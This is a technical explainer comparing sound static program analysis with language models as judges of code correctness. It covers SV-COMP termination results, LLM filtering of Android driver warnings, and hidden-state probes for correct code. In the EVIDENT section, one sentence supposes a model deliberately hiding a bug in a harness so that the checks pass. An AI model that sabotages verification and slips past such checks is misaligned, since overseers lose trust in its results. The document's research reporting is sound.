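Cousot and colleagues also prove a version of Rice's theorem for analysers. If a domain describes what programs compute, and at least one description is true of some programs but not of others, no analyser can always return the most precise true description. Such a domain also has no best sound analyser, because any sound analyser can be improved to give a better answer for one more program, as with Valmari's three-way testers.

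### Other trade-offs between missed bugs and false alarms

Miné, following an earlier classification by the Cousots, describes three ways around undecidability: giving up full automation, generality or completeness. Proof assistants and similar tools rely on a person to guide the proof. Model checkers restrict the problem to cases that an algorithm can decide. Sound static analysers run automatically on any program in the language, but can raise false alarms. In practice, many tools also give up soundness, so they miss some bugs.

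| Method | Can it miss a bug it looks for? | Can it raise a false alarm? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof with human guidance | no | no, but an attempted proof may fail | human effort |
| Sound type system | no | yes | programmers must rewrite some good programs |
| Sound abstract interpretation | no | yes | someone must examine the alarms |
| Bounded model checking | yes, beyond the bound | no, if its model of the language is exact | covers only part of the executions |
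| Testing and under-approximation | yes | no, if its model of the language is exact | cannot show that a program is correct |
| "Soundy" analysis | yes, mostly in known places | yes | the guarantee has exceptions |

**Type systems.** A type checker is a simple static analyser that most programmers use every day. It rejects a program that might add a number to a piece of text, even if the faulty line can never run. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) gives the example of a function that takes x and applies x to itself. For the function to have a type, x would have to be a function whose input has the same type as x, and common type systems have no such type. They reject the function, although it works when x is the function that returns its input unchanged. Programmers accept such false alarms because they can usually rewrite the code in a form that passes.

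**Bounded model checking.** A bounded model checker such as CBMC, which works on C programs, examines only a finite part of a program's executions, for example those with at most 10 passes through each loop. With a bound of 50 passes, it can prove the running example correct, since the only run makes exactly 50. For the version that reads an even number n and counts up to it, a bound of 10 passes covers every n up to 20 but none above it. The checker can find errors within the bound or show that there are none, but it misses errors that take more passes to reach.

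**Under-approximation.** An interval analysis over-approximates, because its description includes every state that can occur and perhaps some that can't. An under-approximation includes only states that can occur, and perhaps not all of them. Peter O'Hearn built a formal system on this idea in 2020 and called it incorrectness logic. Bruni and Gori (2024), in *Program analysis*, compare it with Hoare's logic. If post(P) is the set of final states that the program C can reach from states satisfying P, then:

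- {P} C {Q} means that post(P) ⊆ Q, so every final state satisfies Q.
- [P] C [Q] means that Q ⊆ post(P), so the program can reach every state that satisfies Q.

Bruni and Gori illustrate this with a program that starts with y = 0 and sets y to 42 if x is even. The claim [y = 0] C [y = 42] is false because its result includes the state where x is 1 and y is 42, which the program cannot reach. Adding "and x is even" to the result makes the claim true.

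The two logics allow different shortcuts. A proof of correctness has to cover every path, though it may leave out details about the values. A proof of a bug may skip entire paths, as long as it includes no impossible state on the paths it keeps. For example, following the one path for n = 7 is enough to show that the version with input n is wrong, without a loop invariant or any information about other inputs.

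Le, Raad and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Real Bugs in Big Programs with Incorrectness Logic*, used a version of this logic to build Pulse-X, a tool that looks for memory errors. It examines each function separately, so it has to decide what to report without knowing how the rest of the program uses the function. For example, a function that writes to the memory address x crashes if x is the null address, which points to nothing, but perhaps no caller ever passes the null address. Pulse-X generally reports only errors that do not depend on what the caller does. Le and colleagues proved that if the program ever uses a function with such an error, some real run reaches the error.

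Pulse-X found 15 new bugs in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and the maintainers confirmed and fixed them. A maintainer at first dismissed one report as a false alarm, because a function called app_malloc stops the program when it runs out of memory. Pulse-X's error trace showed that the code was using a different function with the same name, which did not stop the program. Pulse-X did raise some false alarms, all involving code it could not examine. The theorem rules out false alarms only within its mathematical model of programs.

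Many analysers are deliberately unsound, meaning that they can miss bugs, and they also raise false alarms. *In Defense of Soundiness* explains why designers accept unsoundness. Java programs can use a feature called reflection to call a function whose name they work out as they run. A sound analyser that can't determine the name must assume that the program might call almost anything. Its descriptions of the program then become too vague to be useful, and so large that the analysis may never finish. Designers often make the analyser ignore such calls instead, which can leave much of a program unanalysed.

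It is hard to avoid these gaps by choosing other programs to analyse. According to the manifesto, very few JavaScript programs above a certain size do without "eval". A claim that an analysis is sound "except for eval" therefore leaves out most large JavaScript programs. Smaragdakis also notes that published soundness proofs usually cover a limited language without such features. A 2024 study presented at the software-testing conference ISSTA still found that no existing approach significantly improved soundness, including tools designed specifically for reflection.

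The missed bugs may be acceptable if the tool only helps programmers find errors or navigate their code, but they are not acceptable if someone wants to rely on the absence of warnings, for example in aircraft control software.

Engineers can restrict the programs they analyse instead of weakening the guarantee. Astrée, an analyser that researchers at the École normale supérieure in Paris began developing in 2001, checks control software written in C for errors such as invalid arithmetic and access outside an array. It combines intervals with many other domains, including octagons, which can record limits on the sum or difference of two variables. Miné (2012), in *(Non-Relational) Numerical Abstract Domains*, reports that Astrée analysed Airbus programs of up to a million lines in about 40 hours and raised no alarms. Because Astrée is designed to be sound for this kind of code, the absence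 of alarms amounts to a proof that the errors it checks for cannot occur. Proving that the software flies the aircraft correctly would need a separate specification.

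## How do a language model's verdicts differ from a sound analysis?

On a standard collection of C programs, the best language models of 2025 predicted whether programs terminate about as well as the best specialised tools. But a sound analysis can err only by raising false alarms, while a language model can also miss real bugs. If a model is used on its own to filter a sound analysis's warnings, it can dismiss real bugs and still be more accurate overall than the analysis.

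### A contest with lopsided penalties

In the annual International Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP), verification tools analyse the same set of programs. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé et al., 2026) tested five language models on all 2,328 C programs from the termination category of the 2025 contest. A program counts as terminating only if it stops on every possible input, and about two thirds of these programs do. The programs average about 6,000 tokens, and the longest has nearly 97,000.

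The possible answers are "terminates", "can run forever" and "unknown". An answer of "terminates" needs no evidence, but "can run forever" needs a witness, which in this contest is a graph of a path that enters a loop and repeats it forever. Sultan and colleagues passed each witness to UAutomizer, a verification tool that can also check whether a witness describes a real infinite run.

| Answer | Points if the program always terminates | Points if it can run forever |
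|---|---|---|
| "terminates" | +2 | −32 |
| "can run forever" | −16 | +1 with a valid witness, otherwise 0 |
| "unknown" | 0 | 0 |

A wrong "terminates" verdict is the most harmful error because it is a missed bug, and someone may deploy the program and find that it hangs. A wrong "can run forever" verdict is a false alarm, which wastes a programmer's time.

The penalties also make guessing lose points on average. If a model's answer "terminates" is right with probability p, it earns 2p − 32(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only if p is above 32/34, or about 94%. The threshold for "can run forever" is the same if the witness is always valid, but it rises to about 97.5% if only 41% of the witnesses for correct answers are valid.

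### Scores close to the best tools

Sultan and colleagues collected 20 answers per program from each model and scored them in two ways. The first used one answer chosen at random. The second used ten answers, ignored any that were "unknown", and kept the verdict only if the rest agreed. Otherwise, the verdict became "unknown".

| Model or tool | Score with a single answer | Score with ten-vote consensus | Programs without a consensus |
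|---|---|---|---|
| PROTON (tool) | 3,685 | | |
| GPT-5 | 3,211 | 3,520 | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2,737 | 3,448 | 8% |
| UAutomizer (tool) | 3,334 | | |
| CWM | 1,491 | 3,129 | 22% |
| Qwen3-32B | 225 | 2,895 | 23% |
| AProVE (tool) | 2,219 | | |
| GPT-4o | −5,145 | 546 | 30% |

The maximum was 4,079 points. With ten votes, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have come second and third, behind PROTON. GPT-4o, the only model in the study that does not reason at length before answering, scored far below zero with single answers, which is worse than a tool that always answered "unknown" would have done.

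Qwen3-32B gained more from voting than the other reasoning models. Without voting, most of its answers were right, but the penalties for wrong ones left its score barely above zero. Voting changed many of its doubtful answers to "unknown", which carries no penalty.

The ranking is less reliable than it appears in the table. The contest divides the programs into four groups and weights them equally, although one has only 34 programs and another has about 1,820. One wrong "terminates" verdict in the small group therefore lowers a score by about 548 points, more than three times the gap between GPT-5 and PROTON, while the same error in the large group lowers it by about 10.

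The models also had more computing time than the tools in some respects, since consensus requires ten runs per program, while the tools were limited to 15 minutes of processor time. Sultan and colleagues note that the computing resources are not directly comparable and that their models were not official entrants.

Not every competing tool is a sound verifier, either. PROTON proves many cases of non-termination, but when it finds none, it can fall back on termination checks that Sultan and colleagues describe as high-confidence. In the following year's results (SV-COMP, 2026), PROTON won again with 3,368 of 3,734 points, while Graves-CPA finished at −994. Graves-CPA scored above zero in two of the four groups and zero in a third, but it lost 115 points on the 34 programs in the smallest group. Because the groups are weighted equally, that loss made its overall score negative.

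By contrast, *Circuit-Based Program Verification* (2026) reports that its tool, CPV, solved the second-largest number of termination tasks in a comparison and gave no wrong answers. CPV is strongest at finding endless loops, which it detects when a program returns to an earlier state.

### Right answers without valid evidence

Only 41.4% of GPT-5's correct "can run forever" verdicts came with a witness that UAutomizer accepted. The figure was 40.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and between 25% and 31% for the other three models. GPT-5 always wrote its witnesses in the right format, so its failures were in their content. The missing witnesses lowered its score only slightly because it lost just one point for each.

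These percentages probably understate what the models could achieve in the contest, because it accepts a witness if any of several validators does. A model may also have correctly identified why the loop never ends but made a mistake in translating the explanation into a graph, so a rejected witness doesn't show that the model guessed.

Sultan and colleagues tested a simpler kind of evidence by asking models for a condition that describes exactly which inputs make the program run forever. For example, if the running example added 2 to i while i was not n, the right condition would be "n is odd or negative", assuming numbers can grow without limit. The solver Z3 then checked whether the model's condition was logically equivalent to one that human annotators had written.

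On 40 short programs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the right condition for an endless loop 87% of the time and a valid graph 80% of the time. On 40 programs whose conditions involved products or squares, it gave the right condition 77% of the time. Some of its wrong conditions covered only some of the inputs that cause the loop. These failed the test, but a programmer could still have used them to find the bug.

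### Length, threads and memorisation

All the models did worse on longer programs. The programs that GPT-5 correctly judged to terminate averaged 4,422 tokens, while those it wrongly judged to terminate averaged 13,492. Longer programs usually also have more variables and more complicated control flow, so Sultan and colleagues don't claim that length itself causes the errors.

GPT-5 made almost no errors on simple loops, arrays and recursion. It failed on 15% of a group of multi-threaded programs, in which several parts run at once and can interleave in many ways. In most of those failures, it wrongly claimed that the program could run forever.

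The programs and their correct answers are public, so the models may have seen them in training. Sultan and colleagues give several reasons to think that memorisation does not explain the results:

- The models could write conditions for non-termination, a format in which the answers were not available online.
- Scores fell as programs became longer and more complex.
- Models that reason did much better than GPT-4o.
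- Replacing the names of functions and variables did not lower the scores.

The first reason is the strongest, but it covers only a small set of programs, and the original 40 were short. The second and third would also fit partial memorisation, since a newer model could remember more and a short program could be easier to recognise. The renaming test used a separate set of small Python programs, not the 2,328 C programs.

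Sultan and colleagues leave tests on systematically rewritten and newly generated programs to future work. They say their results describe how models behave on programs like those in SV-COMP and are not definitive evidence of general reasoning about what programs do. The study used only C programs and a single prompt, and models can be sensitive to a prompt's wording.

### The same question on small Python programs

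The Python programs came from *CWM* (2025), which introduced Meta's Code World Model, a model trained partly on records of programs running. The paper's termination test, HaltEval-prelim, has 230 small programs, half of which terminate on every input. A language model translated them from C, and people checked that the answers about termination were still right.

A model that claimed a program could run forever had to supply an input that would make it do so. The claim earned credit if the program could in fact run forever and was still running on that input after five seconds. This test is slightly lenient, because the program might have stopped on that input a second later.

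| Model | Immediate answer | Prompted to reason step by step | Trained reasoning mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWM | 37% | 55% | 94% |
| Qwen3-32B | 49% | 68% | 94% |
| Llama-3-70B | 43% | 48% | |

None of the models beat the 50% score they would get by always answering "terminates" unless they wrote out some reasoning. This fits the earlier results about how little a transformer can compute in one pass, although the test changed how the models answered as well as how long they could compute.

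The CWM paper describes the high scores as surprising, because termination is undecidable and was therefore expected to be hard to judge. But undecidability is a result about programs in general, and it doesn't imply that the 230 programs in the test are hard to judge. The paper also warns that these programs are small and that real software may have hundreds or thousands of terminating loops for each one that never ends.

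If few loops can run forever, most of a model's warnings may be false even when the model is usually right. Suppose a model correctly classifies 94% of the loops that always terminate and 94% of those that can run forever, and that one loop in 1,000 can run forever. Among 100,000 loops, it would find 94 of the 100 endless ones but also raise 5,994 false alarms, so only about 1.5% of its warnings would be correct.

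### Newer models still miss violations

In *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces*, Bayer, Zetzsche and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 500 shorter programs from SV-COMP 2025. The questions covered termination, memory errors, numeric overflow, whether a program can reach a forbidden line, and data races, in which two threads use the same memory at once without coordination. Half the programs violated the property being checked. The models answered without an extended chain of thought.

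Claude Opus 4.7 did best, correctly judging 98.3% of the programs that satisfied the property and 92.0% of those that violated it. All 14 models were better at confirming that a property held than at detecting a violation, and four detected fewer than half of the violations. Their errors therefore tended to be missed bugs, which a sound analysis rules out.

The models missed more violations in longer programs. Qwen3-32B detected 90.0% of violations in programs of up to 25 lines but 32.1% in programs of 101 to 200 lines. Claude Opus 4.7 detected only 77.7% at that length. For most models, accuracy on programs that satisfied the property stayed stable as length increased.

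One of the programs reads an unsigned 32-bit integer x and subtracts 2 until x is 0. If x starts odd, the loop never ends, because subtracting 2 always leaves an odd number. Even when x reaches 1, the next subtraction wraps around to 4,294,967,295, which is also odd. Mistral Large 3's answer included the wraparound but also the false conclusion that x must eventually reach 0.

Bayer and colleagues used a language model to sort 1,069 missed violations by cause. In 44% of them, the model being tested overlooked the case that triggers the error. In another 27%, it identified the bug but then wrongly dismissed it. Faulty logic or arithmetic caused 19%, and confusing "for some input" with "for every input" caused 8%, mostly in questions about termination.

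Further training can change the balance of errors. Bayer and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 3,208 records from a tool that explores a program's paths with symbols in place of input values. The trained model detected 67.3% of violations when it used a chain of thought, compared with 49.4% for the original model without a chain of thought. Its accuracy on programs that satisfied the property fell from 90.7% to 78.0%, mainly because it more often ran out of space before answering. Training on a larger set of 34,495, most of which contained no proven bug, made detection worse than before.

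### A bounds check that doesn't protect the array

Confirming a warning takes one execution that reaches the error, but dismissing it requires showing that no execution does. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) stud、ied what happens when a language model decides which warnings to dismiss. The study used 200 warnings that two static analysers raised about Android kernel drivers, the code that connects the operating system to hardware. Forty were real bugs and 160 were false alarms.

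One of the bugs is in an audio driver. In simplified form, the code does this:

```
reject the request if value is above 16
set n to value
set i to 1
while i is below n:
    write to items[i]
    add 1 to i
```

The array "items" has 16 places, numbered 0 to 15. The check seems to guarantee that n is at most 16, so the last write would go to items[15], which is safe.

However, "value" is a 64-bit number that can be negative, and n has only 32 bits. A user can send −4,294,967,279, which is −(2^32 − 17). This is below 16, so it passes the check. The program then copies only the lowest 32 bits into n, which gives 17. The loop then writes to items[16], outside the array.

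An earlier language-model filter and a human reviewer had both dismissed this warning. The check and the write are in the same few lines, but the type of "value" is defined elsewhere. The manufacturer had already released a fix for the bug.

### Higher accuracy with more hidden bugs

Li and colleagues compared their own system, EVIDENT, in which a sound analyser made the final decision, with three systems in which GPT-5.5 made it. The three were BugLens, an earlier system for filtering warnings, and two versions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which could search the full kernel source code. One version of Codex had extra instructions to avoid dismissing real bugs. The last two rows of the table show trivial policies for comparison.

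| System | False alarms removed, of 160 | Real bugs dismissed, of 40 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BugLens | 127 | 14 | 76.5% |
| Codex | 124 | 18 | 73.0% |
| Codex, told to avoid missing bugs | 123 | 11 | 76.0% |
| EVIDENT | 102 | 0 | 71.0% |
| Dismiss every warning | 160 | 40 | 80.0% |
| Keep every warning | 0 | 0 | 20.0% |

EVIDENT has the lowest accuracy of the four real systems, but it is the only one that dismissed no confirmed bug. Accuracy is the number of false alarms removed plus the number of bugs kept, divided by the 200 warnings, so dismissing a bug lowers it as much as keeping a false alarm. Since false alarms outnumber bugs by four to one, discarding every warning would give 80% accuracy, more than any system in the study achieved.

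BugLens removed 25 more false alarms than EVIDENT and dismissed 14 more bugs. The difference of 11 warnings gives it an advantage of 5.5 percentage points. But it saved fewer than two inspections of harmless warnings for each additional bug it dismissed, which is a poor trade if a bug could let an attacker take control of a phone.

When explicitly told to be careful, Codex still dismissed 11 bugs, down from 18, and removed almost as many false alarms as before.

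The pattern was similar with other models. EVIDENT dismissed no confirmed bug with any of the four models it used, while BugLens dismissed between 4 and 17. The main effect of weaker models was that EVIDENT removed fewer false alarms. With GPT-5.4 mini, it removed only 78 and reached no result on 47 warnings, all of which it kept.

### A model that builds the context

Frama-C/Eva, the abstract interpreter inside EVIDENT, can follow the value in the audio driver through the check and into the 32-bit variable, but analysing an entire kernel that precisely is impractical. Analysing only the few lines around the write would lose facts that the rest of the kernel establishes.

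EVIDENT therefore asks a language model to write a harness, a small C program that prepares the necessary objects and calls the relevant part of the driver. It then works as follows:

1. The model looks up definitions in the kernel's source code and writes the harness.
2. EVIDENT checks the harness for several typical mistakes and sends any it finds back to the model for repair.
3. Eva analyses the accepted harness together with the original driver code.
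4. EVIDENT dismisses the warning only if Eva rules out the error. It keeps the warning if Eva finds that the error might occur, or if any earlier step fails.

The model could still hide a bug by writing the wrong harness. For the audio driver, it might restrict "value" to between 0 and 16 on the grounds that it normally falls in that range. Eva would then correctly prove that the error can't occur in the harness, but the harness would be a different program from the one on the phone.

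EVIDENT reduces this risk by not letting the model choose numeric inputs. The model only marks where an input enters, and EVIDENT allows every value that the input's type permits. Three further checks look for mistakes in the finished harness:

- **Input range.** EVIDENT compares each input's range just after the harness creates it with its range when the driver code starts, to detect whether the harness has narrowed it in between.
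- **Reaching the reported operation.** If a badly built object makes the analysis stop early, Eva raises no alarm at the suspicious write, but only because it never got there.
- **Following the reported path.** The original warning lists the places that a dangerous value passes through. If Eva reaches a later place but not an earlier one, the harness may have skipped part of the path.

Li and colleagues tested the effect of these restrictions. When GPT-5.5 chose the input values itself and EVIDENT did not check the harness, the system dismissed nine real bugs, eight of them because the chosen ranges were too narrow. It dismissed one with unrestricted inputs but no checks, and none with all the restrictions in place.

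In another variant, GPT-5.5 received Eva's results and made the final decision itself. It removed four fewer false alarms than Eva had and dismissed four real bugs. For three of those bugs, it was wrong about how C handles integers, and for the fourth it disregarded an alarm that Eva had raised. Giving a model the output of a sound analysis therefore doesn't make its own verdict sound.

### The harness is not proved faithful

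Eva's result applies to the real driver only if every execution that triggers the bug in the driver has a counterpart in the harness. EVIDENT does not prove that such counterparts always exist. A proof would require a precise analysis of the original program, which the harness was meant to avoid.

The three checks cover specific mistakes that Li and colleagues had seen. A harness could pass all three and still omit a relationship between two inputs, or a kernel state, that a bug depends on. The third check confirms that Eva can reach the listed places, but not that a single run visits them in order. The checks also rely on the model trying to follow its instructions, so they don't protect against a model that deliberately hides a bug.

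The finding that no bugs were dismissed therefore rests on only 40 bugs. If they were a random sample, a true miss rate of about 7% would still produce no misses about one time in 20. Li and colleagues finalized the checks before the main evaluation, but they had developed them on harnesses for the same 200 warnings, using a different model, so the result may be somewhat better than it would be on new warnings.

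EVIDENT's caution led it to keep 58 false alarms when it used GPT-5.5. In 22 cases, Eva was not precise enough to use a safety check in the code. In 21, the harness replaced a function with a simplified model that lost a fact the real function guarantees. In nine, the harness left out checks that callers make. Such omissions make the analysis consider extra executions, so they can preserve a false alarm but can't hide a bug.

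### What a wrong or missing verdict means

| | Sound static analysis | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for trust | a proof that covers every program in the language | an error rate on a sample of programs |
| Possible errors | false alarms | false alarms and missed bugs |
| Effect of comments and names | none | can change the verdict |
| Effect of rewriting code without changing its behaviour | can add or remove false alarms | can turn a right verdict into a wrong one, in either direction |
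| Meaning of "don't know" | the analysis could not exclude the error | the model declined to answer, or several answers disagreed |

A proof of soundness covers even programs designed to fool the analyser, although actual tools can be wrong, as the negative scores in SV-COMP show. An error rate measured on one set of programs may not carry over to others. For example, GPT-5's low error rate on simple loops would not have predicted its performance on multi-threaded programs from the same contest well.

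A sound analysis can raise false alarms but never misses a bug of the kind it checks for, so its users can accept the programs it passes and inspect only the rest. A language model can make both kinds of error, so both groups need inspection. People usually have less reason to look at a program that passed, so missed bugs can stay hidden for a long time.

Rewriting a program without changing what it does can add or remove a sound analyser's false alarms, as it did in the running example, but it can't make the analyser miss an error it covers. A language model has no such guarantee, and even a comment might change its verdict. Bayer and colleagues removed all comments from their programs because a model could have read the right answer in them.

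These studies leave open how much rewriting a program affects a model's verdicts, since Sultan and colleagues tested only new names. Even identical text can produce different verdicts. When Qwen3-32B answered ten times for each contest program, its answers differed on 23% of the programs.

A sound analyser answers "maybe" whenever it can't rule out an error, so it can't be overconfident. A language model has to detect its own uncertainty. The prompt in Sultan and colleagues' study included the penalties and recommended abstaining when in doubt, but GPT-5 answered "unknown" only 0.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 0.3%.

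Voting adds a way to abstain from outside the model. It removes errors that vary from one answer to the next, which is why it raised every model's score, but it can't remove errors the model makes every time, such as misunderstanding how numbers wrap around. Ten unanimous votes from one model are therefore much weaker evidence than ten independent checks. Consensus doesn't turn a model into a three-way tester either, since a unanimous answer can be wrong.

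### Evidence that is not in the code

Language models can use information that static analysers can't. An analyser needs a formal specification and either the source code of every component or a model of how the missing parts behave. A language model can read the documentation, look up security warnings about the installed version, and interpret a requirement written in ordinary English.

Models are also easier to redirect. Sultan and colleagues could ask for the inputs that cause an infinite loop by changing the prompt, while the verification tools in the contest would need modification to report them. In EVIDENT, the models identified how drivers connect to the rest of the kernel, which would otherwise take engineers a lot of work for each part of the kernel.

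*Agentic Interpretation* (Mitchell and Wang, 2026) proposes a method for organising this kind of evidence. The method borrows its structure from static analysis. It divides a question into smaller claims, attaches them to points in the program, and updates them until nothing changes. An abstract interpreter records which values a variable can have, but this method records whether the evidence for each claim is absent, weak or strong, and does the same for the evidence against it.

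Their invented example is a program that handles money transfers. It uses one outside library to read a request and another to check its signature, and the source code of both is missing. The question is whether the program processes only valid, signed requests. The analysis could go like this:

1. The model reads the first library's documentation and records weak support for the claim that it is safe.
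2. It reads the program's own code and finds that the function that makes the transfer doesn't check the data it receives. This is strong evidence against the claim that this function validates its data.
3. Since the function relies on the libraries for protection, the method sends the model back to examine them more closely.
4. The model now searches for a specific type of attack and finds a published warning about the installed version of the first library. It records strong evidence against that library's safety, and then against the safety of the whole program.

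A general search in the first step missed the published warning. The model found it only after another part of the analysis showed what to look for.

Mitchell and Wang prove that the process always stops if the number of claims is finite and each call to the model ends. Evidence can only get stronger, and with three levels on each side, a claim can change at most four times. The seven claims in the example can therefore change at most 28 times in total. After each change, the method re-examines only finitely many other claims.

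The proof doesn't establish whether the final answer is right. The model judges how strong each piece of evidence is, and the result can depend on the order in which it examines the claims. In the basic version, it also can't withdraw a judgment. If it mistakenly treats a warning about another version of the library as strong evidence, that judgment remains, although a person can find the mistake from the recorded source. Mitchell and Wang had not built or tested the system when they published the proposal in May 2026.

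## Do a model's internal states encode whether code is correct?

A language model's hidden states often carry information about whether a program will pass its tests. A simple formula can extract this information, and it sometimes identifies working code better than the model's stated confidence does. The information may not be about correctness itself, because working and failing programs also tend to differ in style, origin and task difficulty.

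Models sometimes identify a bug and then dismiss it, as in the tests of 14 models described above, so a wrong verdict doesn't show that the model lacked the relevant information.

### Extracting a correctness direction

The usual method looks for a direction, a vector with as many entries as a hidden state, along which correct and incorrect programs separate:

1. Collect pairs of programs for the same task, one that passes the task's tests and one that fails.
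2. Run the model on each program x together with its task, and record the hidden state h(x) at one layer, for example at the last token.
3. Compute a vector v that separates the two groups of hidden states.
4. Score a new program by how far its hidden state lies along v.

The simplest choice for v is the difference of means, where ā₊ is the average hidden state of the correct programs and ā₋ that of the incorrect ones:

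v = ā₊ − ā₋

The alternative is principal component analysis (PCA), which starts from the difference dᵢ between the two hidden states in each pair. It subtracts the average difference d̄ and takes the unit vector u that maximises

Σᵢ ⟨dᵢ − d̄, u⟩²

The brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. PCA first subtracts the average difference, so it picks the direction in which the differences vary most, which may not be the one they share. Suppose hidden states had only two entries, and subtracting the incorrect program's state from the correct program's gave (1, 3), (1, −3), (1, 2) and (1, −2) for four pairs. The difference of means is (1, 0), so it uses only the first entry, which is always higher for the correct program. Subtracting this average leaves differences only in the second entry, so PCA picks that one, although it is unrelated to correctness.

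With either method, the score of a program x is

s(x) = σ ⟨h(x), v⟩ / ‖v‖

where ‖v‖ is the length of v. PCA doesn't determine which end of its direction means "correct", so σ is +1 or −1, whichever fits most of the labelled examples. For the difference of means, σ is always +1. Researchers repeat the procedure for every layer and keep the layer that works best on separate validation pairs. The score has no natural cut-off between correct and incorrect, so they mainly use it to compare programs written for the same task.

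### Picking the correct program out of four

*On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues, 2025) applied the PCA method to four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each task, each model had to pick the benchmark's reference solution from a set that also contained three failing attempts by other language models.

One task was to add up the odd numbers in even positions of a list, counting from 0. For the list 3, 4, 5, 7 the answer is 8. A failing attempt used the odd positions instead, which gives 7. CodeLlama, one of the four models, assigned this attempt a higher probability than the reference solution, and it didn't state higher confidence in the reference solution either.

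The best direction for each model and benchmark picked the reference solution 41% to 63% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. It beat the alternatives by 9 to 29 percentage points. These included choosing the program whose text had the highest probability under the model, and asking the model to rate each program or call it true or false. Fitting took seconds and used as few as five pairs.

The table shows results for BigCodeBench, a set of Python tasks that use outside libraries. The last two columns come from a second experiment, in which each model wrote ten programs per task and one was chosen using the direction.

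| Model | Most probable of four | Best stated confidence, of four | Direction, of four | Random choice from own ten | Direction, from own ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 5.7% | 28.9% | 51.1% | 3.5% | 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 5.0% | 41.1% | 54.4% | 5.7% | 4.9% |
| CodeLlama | 4.8% | 24.7% | 50.3% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| OpenCoder | 6.4% | 27.3% | 56.3% | 7.6% | 6.8% |

The scores in the first column are far below chance. The models nearly always assigned a higher probability to at least one failing attempt than to the reference solution, so the two kinds of program must differ in ways that a model can easily detect. Language models had written all the failing attempts, while the correct program always came with the benchmark. A direction could therefore do well by tracking where a program came from.

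The second experiment removes this cue, because the same model wrote all ten candidates. The directions in the table, which came from BigCodeBench pairs, did no better than random choice for any model. The shortfalls were only three to eight of 367 tasks, too small to show that the directions were worse than random. Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues also fitted directions to a small artificial set in which one language model wrote both the correct and the incorrect programs. These directions beat random choice for three of the four models, again by three to eight tasks.

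Results on HumanEval, a set of easier programming problems, were mixed. Compared with random choice, the direction fitted to HumanEval raised Qwen2.5-Coder's success from 64.5% to 85.1% but lowered OpenCoder's from 76.9% to 63.6%.

Ranking helps more if a developer is willing to examine several programs. For Mistral on HumanEval, a single attempt solved 34.7% of the tasks. The five top-ranked programs included a working one for 64.5% of the tasks, close to the 67.8% for all ten. On BigCodeBench, the best variant improved on a single attempt by 51% on average, but random ordering also gave a 32.5% improvement, because having several tries helps in any order.

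### Pairs that differ only in the bug

In a follow-up, *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026), Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues tested 576 configurations on the same four models and two benchmarks. They varied the formula for v, the tokens at which they read the hidden states, the prompt wording and the source of the training pairs.

The difference of means generally beat PCA, but the best place to read the hidden states depended on the benchmark. With one neutral prompt, averaging over the program's tokens gave 71% to 77% accuracy on BigCodeBench, and the last token gave 48% to 54%. On HumanEval the last token was better, with 65% to 75% compared with 50% to 64% for averaging. Directions were also less accurate when the training pairs didn't come from the benchmark being tested. On BigCodeBench, the average over all configurations fell from 52%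 to 35% with pairs from another benchmark, and to 22% with the artificial set.

Ribeiro and colleagues then tried to make the bug the only difference within each training pair. They took reference solutions and made one small edit to each, such as changing a plus to a minus or deleting a statement, and kept the edited copies that failed the tests. If differences in style had been making the direction worse, these pairs should have given a better one.

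| Benchmark | Separating new pairs of the same kind | Picking one of four, fitted to edited copies | Picking one of four, fitted to independent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | 83.3% | 19.6% | 56.7% |
| HumanEval | 71.6% | 47.6% | 52.8% |

On BigCodeBench, the direction separated originals from edited copies well but did worse than chance at picking the reference solution from independent attempts. The choice of layer was part of the problem, since choosing it on BigCodeBench's own tasks raised the result to 32.9%, still far below 56.7%. Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that telling a program from a damaged copy of itself is a different task from judging an independently written program. The result also fits the suspicion about origin, since training on edited copies provides no information about how reference solutions differ from other models' code.

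The HumanEval result is better evidence that the models encode something about faults. A direction trained only on small edits still picked the right program nearly half the time. It might detect code that reads oddly, because a random deletion often leaves a visible gap. To test for such cues, the researchers had a language model rewrite the faulty copies without fixing the bug. Adding these rewrites to the training pairs barely changed the results, which suggests that the direction doesn't depend on names or formatting.

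### A signal that exists before the program

Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, read Qwen3-4B's hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code, for 444 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. The model solved 40% of the problems on the first attempt.

The probe's AUC was 0.881, meaning that it scores a randomly chosen solved problem above a randomly chosen unsolved one 88% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Longer prompts tend to describe harder problems, and prompt length alone reached an AUC of 0.657. After Di Cicco removed the part of each hidden-state entry that varied linearly with length, the probe still reached 0.842.

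This probe's score can at best estimate how often the model will succeed, because the program doesn't exist yet when the probe is applied. If the model writes ten programs from the same prompt, and six pass and four fail, all ten share one hidden state and one score, so the probe can't be detecting a property of any particular program.

Task difficulty could explain much of this success. The problems ranged from easy to hard, and Di Cicco controlled for length but not for difficulty. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained probes to predict how hard people find Codeforces programming-contest problems. The best probe's ranking correlated with the human ranking at 0.81, where 1 would mean the same order.

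The wording of a problem can also help predict whether a model will solve it. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) predicted success on LiveCodeBench from the words in the prompt alone. For two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, this reached an AUC of 0.84 and 0.86, compared with 0.90 and 0.91 for probes of the model's internal states. For a third model, the words did slightly better than the probe.

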